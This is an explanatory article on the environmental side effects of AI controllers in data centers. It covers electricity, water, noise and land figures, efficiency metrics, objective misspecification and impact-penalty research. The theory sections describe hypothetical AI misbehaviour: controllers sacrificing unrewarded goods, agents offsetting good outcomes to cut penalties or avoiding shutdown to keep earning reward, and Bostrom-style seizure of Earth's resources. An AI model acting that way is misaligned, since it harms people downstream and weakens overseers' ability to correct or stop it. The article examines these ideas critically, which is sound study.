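# Measuring and limiting the environmental side effects of AI-run data centers

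## Data centers, their AI controllers and their surroundings

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Software runs much of that equipment by reading temperatures, water flows and power draw, and adjusting pumps, fans and chillers in response. Some operators now give part of this work to AI, either programs trained on the data center's own records or agents built on large language models. The software that reads the sensors and adjusts the settings is called the controller, whether or not it uses AI.

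A controller's objective is typically to keep energy costs low and the servers within a safe temperature range. That objective doesn't account for effects on the river that supplies the cooling water or on neighbors who hear the fans. A controller could therefore save electricity by drawing more water from the river, and its records would show only an improvement. Research on this problem draws on AI safety, building engineering, ecology and environmental law. Most of the harm measured so far comes from data centers themselves, regardless of the software running them.

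### How much electricity data centers use

Data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate cited in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026). The IEA then projected 945 TWh for 2030. Its April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives 485 TWh for 2025, up 17% in a year, and projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand. By November, the projection for 2030 was roughly 1,000 TWh in the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Data centers used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, based on the total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

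Estimates of the total differ. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) covers a report that puts demand at 447 TWh for 2025 and 565 TWh for 2026. The 8% disagreement about 2025, a year that is already over, suggests how uncertain these totals are. Companies disclose little, and the IEA asks for more systematic reporting. AI's share is even less certain. Huang and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that servers with AI-type accelerator chips used about 15% of data center electricity in 2024. The IEA found that consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025.

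### One kilowatt-hour, from the power station to the outside air

Suppose a gas-fired power station supplies one kilowatt-hour to a data center through the grid. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) assumes that such a station turns about 45% of the fuel's energy into electricity, so it burns about 2.2 kilowatt-hours of gas and releases 1.2 as waste heat. Using the paper's emission factors, the station emits 0.40 kg of carbon dioxide for the delivered kilowatt-hour. A coal station would emit 0.93 kg, along with far more sulfur dioxide, soot and mercury. Cooling the station also consumes water, typically 1.2 liters per kilowatt-hour for gas and 2.2 for coal.

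Some data centers generate their own power, which moves the exhaust from a distant power station to the site. xAI is installing more than 30 gas turbines for daily use at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, according to the World Resources Institute, a research organization. The IEA expects data centers to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation by 2030, mostly in the United States, where getting a grid connection is slow. Because these plants cannot draw on the grid for backup, their owners must build 30% to 70% more capacity than the load requires.

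Nearly every site also keeps backup generators, usually diesel. They run during outages and tests, so their yearly emissions are small, but they pollute heavily while running. Based on Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's emission factors, a diesel generator emits about 45 times as much nitrogen oxide per kilowatt-hour as gas-fired generation when neither has emission controls. The World Resources Institute gives a figure of 200 to 600 times as much as natural gas plants, probably because working plants have pollution controls.

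Inside the building, electricity passes through transformers and battery-backed power supplies, which lose a little of it as heat. Most of what remains goes to the servers, and the rest to cooling. The chips turn practically all the electricity they use into heat, in less and less space. Huang and colleagues note that a conventional rack of servers draws 7 to 10 kilowatts and an AI rack 30 to 100. Fans can remove the heat at lower densities, but at higher densities operators increasingly run liquid through metal plates on the chips.

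A data center's heat usually ends up in a loop of water, often by way of a chiller, a machine that works like a large refrigerator. The loop then releases the heat outdoors. In a cooling tower, warm water trickles down through moving air and part of it evaporates. Evaporating about 1.5 liters removes one kilowatt-hour of heat. The minerals in that water stay behind, so the tower must regularly drain some of the remaining water, called blowdown, into a sewer or river, along with its salts and treatment chemicals. A dry cooler avoids this water use and discharge by blowing air over closed coils. But it cannot cool the loop below the temperature of the air, as evaporation can, so on a hot day the chillers behind a dry cooler use much more electricity.

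A large data center can consume as much as 5 million gallons (19 million liters) of water a day, by the World Resources Institute's figures, and two-thirds of the US sites built or in development since 2022 are in water-stressed areas. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's figures imply that water-cooled chillers use 1.9 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a site consuming 19 million liters a day would draw about 400 megawatts around the clock.

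Every kilowatt-hour a data center uses ends up as heat in the outside air, except for the heat that leaves with discharged water. It enters the air as a moist plume above a cooling tower or a dry, hot stream above a bank of fans.

The cooling fans also make noise. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list levels of 40 to 59 decibels in communities near data centers, alongside a US Environmental Protection Agency guideline of 55 decibels outdoors, above which noise annoys people and interferes with what they are doing. These figures are not directly comparable, because the guideline uses a day-night average that adds 10 decibels to noise between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., and cooling fans run all night. A constant hum of 50 decibels has a day-night average of 56, and any constant hum above just under 49 decibels exceeds the guideline. Diesel generators are far louder, at 86 to 99 decibels from seven meters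 away, but they run for only hours at a time.

Of a data center's exchanges with its surroundings, land use takes the longest to reverse. The World Resources Institute reports that the average US data center site covered 224 acres in 2024, 144% more than in 2022. Many new campuses stand on former farmland. Supplying power also takes land. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid describe a 300-megawatt solar farm in Texas that occupies about 2,300 acres.

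This leaves out the environmental effects of building the data center and its hardware, mainly from mining, chip fabrication and the production of steel and concrete. A controller has little influence over these effects, except when its choices wear hardware out sooner or change how much hardware the operator has to buy.

### PUE, WUE and carbon intensity

The industry sums up these flows in a few ratios, and controllers often have one of them as a target.

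Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a facility uses divided by the energy its computers use. A site that draws 13 million kilowatt-hours in a month, of which the computers get 10 million, has a PUE of 1.3. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.52 in this year's industry survey. At that level, about 66% of the electricity a facility draws reaches its computers. New large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower, but the many older facilities in the survey raise the average. A well-known flaw of PUE is that servers that waste electricity make the ratio look better, because the computers' consumption is the denominator.

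Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of liters consumed on site per kilowatt-hour that the computers use. If a site's computers use 10 million kilowatt-hours in a month and the site evaporates 15 million liters, its WUE is 1.5. Consumption counts only the water that is not returned, so it can be much smaller than withdrawal, which is all the water taken in. Published comparisons sometimes mix the two. For example, *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a comparison of the twenty largest operators, had to calculate Google's value from withdrawals.

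On-site WUE also omits the water that power stations consume. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid combine the two, in liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity that the facility draws:

| | Wind | Natural gas | Coal | Hydropower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the power station | 0.01 | 1.17 | 2.20 | 6.80 |
| Total with air-cooled chiller | 0.04 | 1.20 | 2.23 | 6.83 |
| Total with water-cooled chiller | 1.91 | 3.07 | 4.10 | 8.70 |

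The table makes dry cooling look slightly better than it is, because a dry plant uses more electricity for the same computing. For example, a data center on a coal-powered grid might have a PUE of 1.2 with water-cooled chillers and 1.4 with air-cooled ones. For each kilowatt-hour of computing, the dry plant saves 2.2 liters of water at the site, but generating its extra 0.2 kilowatt-hours consumes 0.4 liters at the power station and emits another 0.19 kg of carbon dioxide. Whether that is a good trade depends on how scarce water is in each place, which neither PUE nor WUE measures.

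The carbon intensity of electricity is the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour. The IEA projects that data centers' emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now, or 0.36 kg for each kilowatt-hour they use. Carbon intensity varies widely by region. The IEA projects that by 2030 gas will supply around 60% of data center electricity in the United States and coal nearly half in China, while renewables will meet around 70% of demand in the European Union (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

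A grid's average emissions intensity is often the wrong number for a controller deciding whether to use one more kilowatt-hour. The controller needs the marginal emissions, which come from whichever power station produces more to meet the added demand. On a grid that gets 60% of its power from wind and 40% from gas, the average intensity is 0.16 kg per kilowatt-hour. If the wind farms are already producing all they can, gas covers any addition, and the marginal figure is 0.40 kg. A controller that used the average would understate the emissions from its choice by more than half. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid also prefer marginal factors for judging added demand. These factors vary by hour and place, and nobody can read them off a meter.

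### What a controller reads and sets

Every few minutes, a cooling controller reads the sensors, estimates what the plant will do next, and chooses set points, which are target values that lower-level equipment then holds by adjusting valves and motor drives. It may raise the temperature of the chilled water leaving the chiller from 18 °C to 20 °C, change how many cooling towers run, or change the outdoor temperature above which sprays wet the coils of a dry cooler. Starting the sprays at a lower outdoor temperature saves electricity but uses more water.

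An agent built on a language model could use much more information. *Agentic AI shows promise* (O'Brien, 2025), a briefing for the Uptime Institute, describes one that takes in data from building management systems, equipment databases and live sensors, reasons about it, acts through software interfaces and learns from the result. Most of this was still theoretical when the briefing appeared. The guardrails it recommends protect the facility's uptime, and the only environmental risk it lists is the electricity that the AI itself uses. It does not mention water, noise or the air outside.

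How much a controller can affect its surroundings depends on what it is allowed to decide. At the most cautious level, it recommends a setting, which an operator accepts or ignores. At the next level, it changes set points itself within limits fixed by engineers, as learned controllers already do in some cooling plants. Operators remain wary of this. Uptime Institute (2026) reports that operators in the 2026 survey trusted AI most for analyzing sensor data and predicting maintenance, and less for autonomous control.

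The software has a wider effect on the surroundings when it also schedules the computing. It can delay a training run until the wind picks up, or send it to a cooler region, which changes when and where water is used and emissions occur. Scheduling also affects the load on the grid. Huang and colleagues describe how power demand at AI sites can swing by megawatts within a second, for instance when a training run pauses to save its progress. Only some operators can manage both the computing and the building. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* points out that companies that control both can tune them as one system, while a landlord with many tenants typically controls only the building.

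A controller in charge of power supply would decide when to run on-site turbines, when to charge batteries and which electricity to buy. Large operators buy much of their clean power through power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts with a wind or solar developer. Many of these agreements are virtual, meaning that the wind or solar farm feeds a different grid and the contract is purely financial, with no electricity delivered to the buyer. Huang and colleagues warn that such purchases may displace little fossil generation near the data center if the clean generation does not match the data center's demand in time or location. A controller set to meet a yearly clean-energy total could do so while nearby gas plants supplied every extra kilowatt-hour.

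No operator appears to have let software decide where to build a data center or what to build there. That decision determines most of the data center's effects on its surroundings, because it fixes which river, grid and neighbors the data center will affect and which habitat it will be built on.

### Side effects, and whose effects they are

Here, a side effect is a change in the surroundings that the controller's objective neither rewards nor penalizes. Economists use a related term, externality, for an uncompensated cost to people outside a transaction. A change is often both, but it can be one without the other. If a city starts charging the full social cost of its water, the externality is gone, but the depleted river is still a side effect unless someone adds the water bill to the controller's objective. If engineers write a water penalty into the objective but the company still pays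 nothing for the damage, the damage is an externality but not a side effect.

Measuring side effects also requires asking what the surroundings would have been like otherwise, either without the data center or with the same data center run by whatever controlled it before the AI. The first comparison gives the effect of the facility, and the second gives the effect of the AI controller.

An imaginary data center beside a river has computers that use one million kilowatt-hours a day. Under its old control system, it has a PUE of 1.30 and evaporates 1.5 million liters of river water a day. An AI controller then runs the cooling towers more and the chillers less, which lowers PUE to 1.27 and raises evaporation to 1.6 million liters a day. The facility's effect on the river is now 1.6 million liters a day, of which the controller is responsible for 100,000 liters, or about 6%. The controller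 also saves 30,000 kilowatt-hours a day. At a marginal emission rate of 0.40 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, this cuts emissions by 12 tonnes a day. It also reduces water consumption by about 35,000 liters a day at a gas plant that may be on a different river.

Readers would learn almost nothing about the AI from an accurate newspaper report that an AI-run data center takes 1.6 million liters of water a day from a river. The operator could also truthfully announce that AI had cut the site's energy use without mentioning the river. The AI controller's effect is smaller than that of the whole data center and harder to measure. A hot week just after the switch to AI control would raise evaporation by itself, so a fair test has to compare periods with similar weather and computing loads.

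The distinction between a data center's effects and its controller's effects shifts as the controller gains authority. Software that adjusts set points has no say over the building, its location or its workload, so it is responsible only for the difference its adjustments make. Once it schedules work across several sites, a fair account has to include every site whose load it changed, because saving water from one river may mean drawing more from another. If software ever chose the site, its effect would have to be measured against the site people would have chosen instead, or against no data center at all. In the latter case, the controller's effect would be the same as the facility's.

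## Theory: why a controller neglects what its objective omits

Suppose a cooling controller's objective counts electricity and server temperature but not the level of the river. If taking more water saves electricity, the controller takes more, however small the saving, because the objective doesn't penalize a lower river. It stops only when the pumps reach full capacity, the plant hits a legal limit, or the river runs low.

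Omitting water from the objective predictably leads the controller to use extra water only if doing so saves electricity. If water use had no effect on electricity use, the objective would favor neither more nor less water, and any effect on the river would be due to chance. If using more water increased electricity use, the controller would limit both, which would spare the river even though the objective omits it.

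In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrate the problem with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but it may not be feasible to list every breakable thing in the room. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no value, so an agent may disrupt the rest for "even a tiny advantage" at its task. They add that machines controlling industrial processes can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct, whereas software that only makes recommendations has less potential to do such harm.

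"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that side effects are likely to be bad on average, because the current state of the world partly reflects what people want, and disturbing it is more likely to make things worse than better. This is convincing for a furnished room but less so for a cooling plant, because the river's present level already reflects how much water the old control system took, and probably nobody chose that system's settings for the river's sake.

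### A 10-megawatt plant in a drought

In an example with illustrative figures, a 10-megawatt plant can remove an hour's heat by evaporating 18 cubic meters of water or by dry cooling, which uses an extra 1.5 megawatt-hours of electricity. The water costs $27 at $1.50 per cubic meter, and the electricity costs $90 at $60 per megawatt-hour.

The plant can also mix the two methods. If it does a share x of its cooling by evaporation, the hourly cost in dollars is 27x + 90(1 − x), or 90 − 63x. The cost falls as x rises, so a cost minimizer sets x = 1 and uses evaporation alone. It does the same in a wet spring and in a drought, because the river's level does not appear in the formula. Over a 30-day drought, the plant evaporates about 13,000 cubic meters of water to save about $45,000.

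The controller would make the same choice for a much smaller saving. If electricity cost only $18.10 per megawatt-hour, dry cooling would cost $27.15 an hour, and the controller would still evaporate all 18 cubic meters of water to save 15 cents.

The controller switches to dry cooling when water costs more than $5 per cubic meter, which is $90 divided by 18. The same threshold helps show whether the controller is doing harm. If a cubic meter left in the river is worth less than $5 to everyone and everything downstream, evaporation is the better choice even when the river counts. Counting carbon raises the threshold. At the 0.40 kg per kilowatt-hour of gas-fired power, dry cooling adds 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour. If each tonne does $50 of damage, dry cooling costs $120 an hour including that damage, and the threshold becomes $6.67. Evaporation could therefore easily be better for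 the environment as well as cheaper in a wet season, and the controller goes wrong because it cannot distinguish wet seasons from dry ones.

### When an incomplete objective makes things worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this kind of neglect leaves people worse off overall. In its model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that people value. For a data center, these might be low costs, cool servers, a full river and quiet nights. People's utility rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The agent receives a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

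Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy rewards. This would increase the proxy, so the agent could not have settled there. The 10-megawatt plant is a simple case, since it settles at the highest evaporation rate its equipment allows.

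This outcome isn't always bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, but their example of a system that recommends content to users shows how it can be. The system has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose the system starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and its designers reward only revenue and engagement. At first utility rises, reaching 20 when all four values are 5, so anyone who evaluated the system early would call it a success. But the optimizer continues until the values are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, which lowers utility to 14.1, less than at the start.

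Their second theorem gives two conditions under which such a loss is certain. One is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this, as when each further dollar saved matters less and each further drop in the river's level matters more. The other is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh the gains. When both conditions hold, every proxy that omits an attribute eventually does harm, whichever algorithm optimizes it.

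For a single cooling plant, the second condition limits the damage. The 10-megawatt plant can evaporate at most 18 cubic meters of water an hour, or 5 liters a second, however good its controller gets. Losing that much would not noticeably change a large river, but a small stream in late summer could lose much of its flow. The potential damage grows if the controller runs more plants or can influence what gets built.

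*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures how bad an outcome is against two reference values. The first, the baseline value, is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and anything lower is harm. Theorists often compare an agent with the best possible one instead, but an agent can fall short of the best and still do good. The second, the orthogonal value, is what people would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences, which is roughly what would be left if the benefits of past human activity disappeared. An outcome is catastrophic to degree η if its value is at or below η times the orthogonal value plus (1 − η) times the baseline value. In the paper's toy grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 7 has undone about a tenth of what people had. A controller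 that dries up a stream does real harm, but that harm is very small on a scale that runs to the loss of everything people have built.

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to require the agent to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. Impact penalties are meant to approximate this, which is difficult because the omitted attributes are numerous and mostly unknown.

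Another remedy is for people to revise the objective as they watch the results. In the model, if nothing limits how destructive the agent can be, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. But revision works if the agent sacrifices omitted attributes only for gains in rewarded ones, the objective always includes the attributes that matter most at the moment, and the world changes slowly compared with the revisions. An operator who adds the river to the objective when a drought begins might meet these conditions, but an annual review would probably come too late.

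### Pollution, prices and human operators

One objection to the omitted-variable argument is that saving energy often cuts pollution too. When gas generators supply the marginal electricity, each kilowatt-hour that a plant saves avoids 0.40 kg of carbon dioxide, even if the controller's objective omits carbon. The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumes that attributes compete for resources, but low energy use and clean air mostly do not. A badly tuned plant may also be able to save energy without making anything else worse, by running its pumps and fans in a better combination.

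Given this reply, the argument applies only to effects that trade off against energy use. In a cooling plant, these are mainly water use and, where faster fans reduce the load on the chillers, noise. Engineers can look for these trade-offs in advance by checking what gets worse when each set point is changed to save electricity.

Laws and prices already account for some of the harm. The 10-megawatt plant pays for its water, so its objective includes the harm to the river but gives it too little weight. If the utility charged $6 per cubic meter during droughts, the same software would switch to dry cooling. But a flat price doesn't rise in a drought, and a legal cap gives a cost minimizer no reason to stay well below it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare the problem to incomplete contracts in economics. People leave things out of contracts by mistake, because some terms are hard to enforce,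 or because thinking through every case takes too much work. Designers leave things out of objectives for similar reasons.

A third reply is that human operators neglect the same variables. An engineer whose bonus depends on the energy bill, or a simple rule programmed decades ago, would also keep evaporating water during the drought. If the old system already relied entirely on evaporation, replacing it with AI would make no difference to the river. The argument therefore applies to any controller, human or automated, and implies extra harm from AI only where AI pursues the objective more thoroughly than its predecessor did.

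A learned controller may sometimes neglect effects that its objective omits. It can compare far more combinations of settings than an engineer has time to try, so it may find trade-offs that the engineer missed. People also act on considerations outside their job descriptions. An engineer who hears about the drought on the radio may turn down the sprays without being asked, but a controller that reads only the plant's sensors cannot learn about the drought. An agent built on a language model could take such news into account, but only if its operator supplied it and let the agent act on it.

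### Infrastructure without limit

Some writers extend this reasoning to the whole planet. To do so, they must also assume that the controller is free of the physical and legal limits on an ordinary one.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses infrastructure profusion. *Malignant AI failure mode*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as converting large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, sacrificing humanity's long-term potential. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* gives an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky: an AI built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The AI's objective in this example omits everything else on Earth that people value.

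A modest goal might not limit an AI's resource use. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* summarizes Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make exactly ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, it could still use more resources to become more certain that there are ten.

Infrastructure profusion requires only that more resources help an AI with its goal and that the goal gives it no reason to leave them alone. It doesn't require a desire to dominate, which the psychologist Steven Pinker, also quoted in the guide, rightly argues does not come with intelligence, the ability to achieve goals. Readers of the guide raised a more practical objection, based on the economist Herbert Simon's point that people usually stop once they find a good enough solution. A designer could likewise give an AI fixed budgets of energy and time, and let it stop once it is 95% sure of success. This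 would block the paperclip example as Bostrom tells it, but only if the AI kept to its budgets.

The argument also assumes that the AI has enormous power. According to an account of Bostrom's reasoning published by the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, the danger comes from a small error in the goals of an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else. A cooling controller has an incomplete objective, but it can't buy land or order chips.

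### Competition as the optimizer

In Bostrom's examples, a programmer supplies the flawed goal. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Pueyo (2018) imagines a case in which nobody has to make a mistake, with superintelligent AI running firms in an economy with few restraints on markets. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster and displace the rest, so competition selects for growth regardless of what anyone intends.

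Pueyo writes the combined retained earnings of all firms in the economy as the value of their production minus wages, payments to investors, depreciation and taxes. The environment enters this formula only through production. A ruined river therefore matters only if it lowers output, regardless of the harm to people and animals downstream.

Greater efficiency does not necessarily reduce total energy use, because people use a service more when efficiency makes it cheaper, an effect called rebound. If each computation takes 20% less energy, total energy use still rises if the amount of computing grows by more than 25%. Pueyo expects that with few legal limits, rebound could be extreme enough to cause general ecological disruption.

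Pueyo's scenario depends heavily on the assumption that governments barely interfere. The formula includes taxes, and a high enough tax on water or carbon would make restraint profitable. Rebound also varies in size, and the formula doesn't require it to exceed the original saving. Pueyo presents the scenario as a thought experiment and calls its uncertainty vast. Here, it mainly shows that fixing each controller's objective may not be enough if competition rewards firms for removing the fix.

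### Do machines need conditions that kill living things?

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen go further, arguing that advanced AI would eventually make Earth uninhabitable whatever goals its designers gave it. They call the process substrate-needs convergence. Ellen's post *The convergent dynamic we missed* starts from an AI that maintains itself without people, constantly repairing, replacing and redesigning its huge population of parts. Neither people nor the AI could foresee all the effects of these changes. Some parts would happen to alter their surroundings in ways that helped more parts like them to exist, and those parts would spread.

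In Landry and Ellen's argument, natural selection takes the place of the optimizer, and the AI's original goals gradually lose their influence. Chip production involves temperatures and chemicals that are deadly to people, and finished hardware tolerates conditions that people cannot. They conclude that the environment would drift from the conditions life needs toward those machines need. Landry estimates that extinction across whole ecosystems would take less than 500 years.

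*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, written with Ellen's help, summarizes the argument in nine steps. In the discussion below it, supporters and skeptics agreed that the crux is the claim that keeping the AI's goals intact would take more control over its parts than any system can have. The summary makes an intuitive case for this claim and leaves the proof to others. A reader who asked for a link to the proof was told that people first had to spend time understanding the premises.

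A critic of Ellen's longer post, *The Control Problem*, argued that a single powerful AI with good goals would notice the drift and prevent it, and could use error-correcting codes to keep its copies almost perfectly free of corruption. Ellen answered that correcting errors at one level of a system gives little assurance about errors at a higher level, such as in how its components behave together, and that monitoring those components requires more components, which have side effects of their own.

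Ellen's answer makes a good case that perfect control is impossible, but that isn't enough to establish the conclusion. As a commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* objected, small errors do not have to accumulate until a system fails. People make mistakes too, yet they run some systems with very low failure rates. Substrate-needs convergence remains a conjecture until someone publishes a proof of the claim about control, and the 500-year figure is one person's estimate.

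Even if the theory of substrate needs convergence is true, it has little relevance to present data centers. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, restricts it to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient and persist over time, but today's data centers depend on people for power, repairs and spare parts.

### Could waste heat from computing overheat the planet?

Pueyo mentions waste heat as an eventual limit on growth, and several papers from 2026 suggest that AI is bringing us close to that limit. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, point out that running computers on fossil or nuclear power adds new heat to the planet, while solar and wind power mostly redirect energy already arriving from the sun. They argue that ecosystems will collapse if the added heat exceeds what Earth can shed, but they give no figure for that limit.

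Data centers used 415 TWh in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. Spread over Earth's surface of 510 trillion square meters, that is about 0.0001 watts of heat per square meter. By comparison, Earth absorbs about 1 watt per square meter more from the sun than it radiates to space. Zhu and Zhu use a record value of 1.36 for this energy imbalance.

| | Watts per square meter of Earth |
|---|---|
| Heat from data centers, 2024 | 0.00009 |
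| Heat from all human energy use | 0.04 |
| Earth's energy imbalance | 1.36 |

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) estimates that the planet is 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming, which it treats as the threshold for irreversible ecological collapse. Warming the planet's surface layers, mainly the upper ocean, by one degree takes about 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so the remaining 0.3 °C would take 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The present energy imbalance adds 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, which gives the paper's "6.5-year countdown".

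The division is correct, but computing contributes almost nothing to the result. Data centers release about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ joules of heat a year, less than 0.01% of the imbalance. By Zhu and Zhu's figures, removing all of that heat would delay the deadline by about four hours.

Data center heat alone would have to grow about 6.4-fold every year to use up the remaining margin in 6.5 years. According to the IEA, data centers' electricity use grew 17% in 2025. After 6.5 years of 6.4-fold growth, data centers would be using energy about 400 times as fast as all of humanity does now. Zhu and Zhu also describe a faster scenario, in which heat from AI shortens the time to four or five years. Even over five years, data center heat would have to grow more than eightfold a year.

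Most of Earth's energy imbalance is solar energy that greenhouse gases keep from escaping, and heat from all human energy use equals only about 3% of the imbalance. Zhu and Zhu's claim depends on treating the whole imbalance as waste heat that humanity has failed to get rid of. They call carbon emissions the main driver and AI's heat a minor factor today, and they calculate the 6.5 years without any contribution from AI. Their countdown is in effect a rough estimate of when ordinary global warming will reach 1.5 °C, combined with the assumption that ecosystems would then collapse.

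Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that if the world's energy demand grew by 15% a year, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. The 15% is their growth rate for AI's electricity demand, but they apply it to all human energy use from the first year. If only data centers grew that fast, starting from their 2024 consumption, the same formula would give about 107 years.

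Neither number is a forecast. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow the growth first, including rising electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data. But their calculation shows that no energy source, however clean, could support such growth on Earth indefinitely.

For now, data centers affect the climate mainly through their emissions, which are about 175 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year based on the IEA's projections. If half of that stays in the air, a standard approximation gives a warming effect of about 0.0001 watts per square meter, roughly the same as the heat the data centers release directly. The direct heat stops when the computers are turned off, but much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and each year's emissions add to it.

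## Theory: penalties for changing the environment

Researchers devised impact penalties to cover harms that a designer doesn't think to list. The designer penalizes the controller for any change to its surroundings, which gives it a reason to leave a nearby river alone even though its objective doesn't include rivers.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most such proposals in one form:

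R(s) = R_task(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the current state of the world, and R_task is the reward for the job itself, such as keeping the energy bill low. The baseline b is the state the designer compares s with, and d measures how far s deviates from b. The number λ, which is zero or more, is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of deviation. The designer has to choose b, d and λ.

A ban on irreversible changes would be simpler than a penalty, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that it would prevent an agent from ever making an omelette, because the agent could not break the eggs. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

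### Three baselines

The simplest choice is the starting-state baseline, the state of the world when the agent began work, but it penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. The customer's eating the sushi would be irreversible, so an agent crossing the room on another errand can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Similarly, a controller that started work in April, when the river was high, would incur a penalty in August for the low water that comes every summer. If it also ran a reservoir, it could reduce that penalty by holding the river at its April level.

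The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi and the river falls in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for either. But the agent is penalized for the good it does. Suppose a controller earns 50 points for closing a valve that leaks treated water into a stream. In the baseline the leak continues, so the clean stream is a deviation, which might carry a penalty of one point an hour. Once the controller has its 50 points, it can end the hourly penalty by reopening the valve, which researchers call offsetting.

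*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. At each step, the penalty is based on the difference between the result of the agent's action and the result of doing nothing for that step. The controller would be penalized once for closing the valve and again if it reopened it.

A one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes its fall. The usual remedy is a rollout, which simulates the future further ahead with and without the action, assumes the agent does nothing afterward in either case, and compares the results.

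Even with rollouts, a penalty can fail to give the agent a reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an example in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the open door and the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The ordinary inaction baseline handles this case correctly because it compares the house with one whose door never opened.

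Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable because the open door was only a means of getting to the store, whereas the clean stream was the purpose of closing the valve. The stepwise baseline removes both kinds of offsetting, and the inaction baseline allows both. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) suggest using the inaction baseline and rewarding the controller in every state where the task remains done, so it earns points for as long as the valve stays closed.

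Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the harm it does while completing the task. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has an incentive to avoid shutdown. And many tasks, including cooling, have no finished state to reward. They propose drawing a causal graph of the task and forbidding the agent from undoing an effect only if that effect follows from the goal. They leave open how to do this for tasks without an end.

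### Relative reachability

The measure of deviation matters as much as the baseline. One candidate is the difficulty of returning to the baseline state, but this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the agent is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues (2018) propose, instead counts how many states have become harder to reach:

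d(s, b) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

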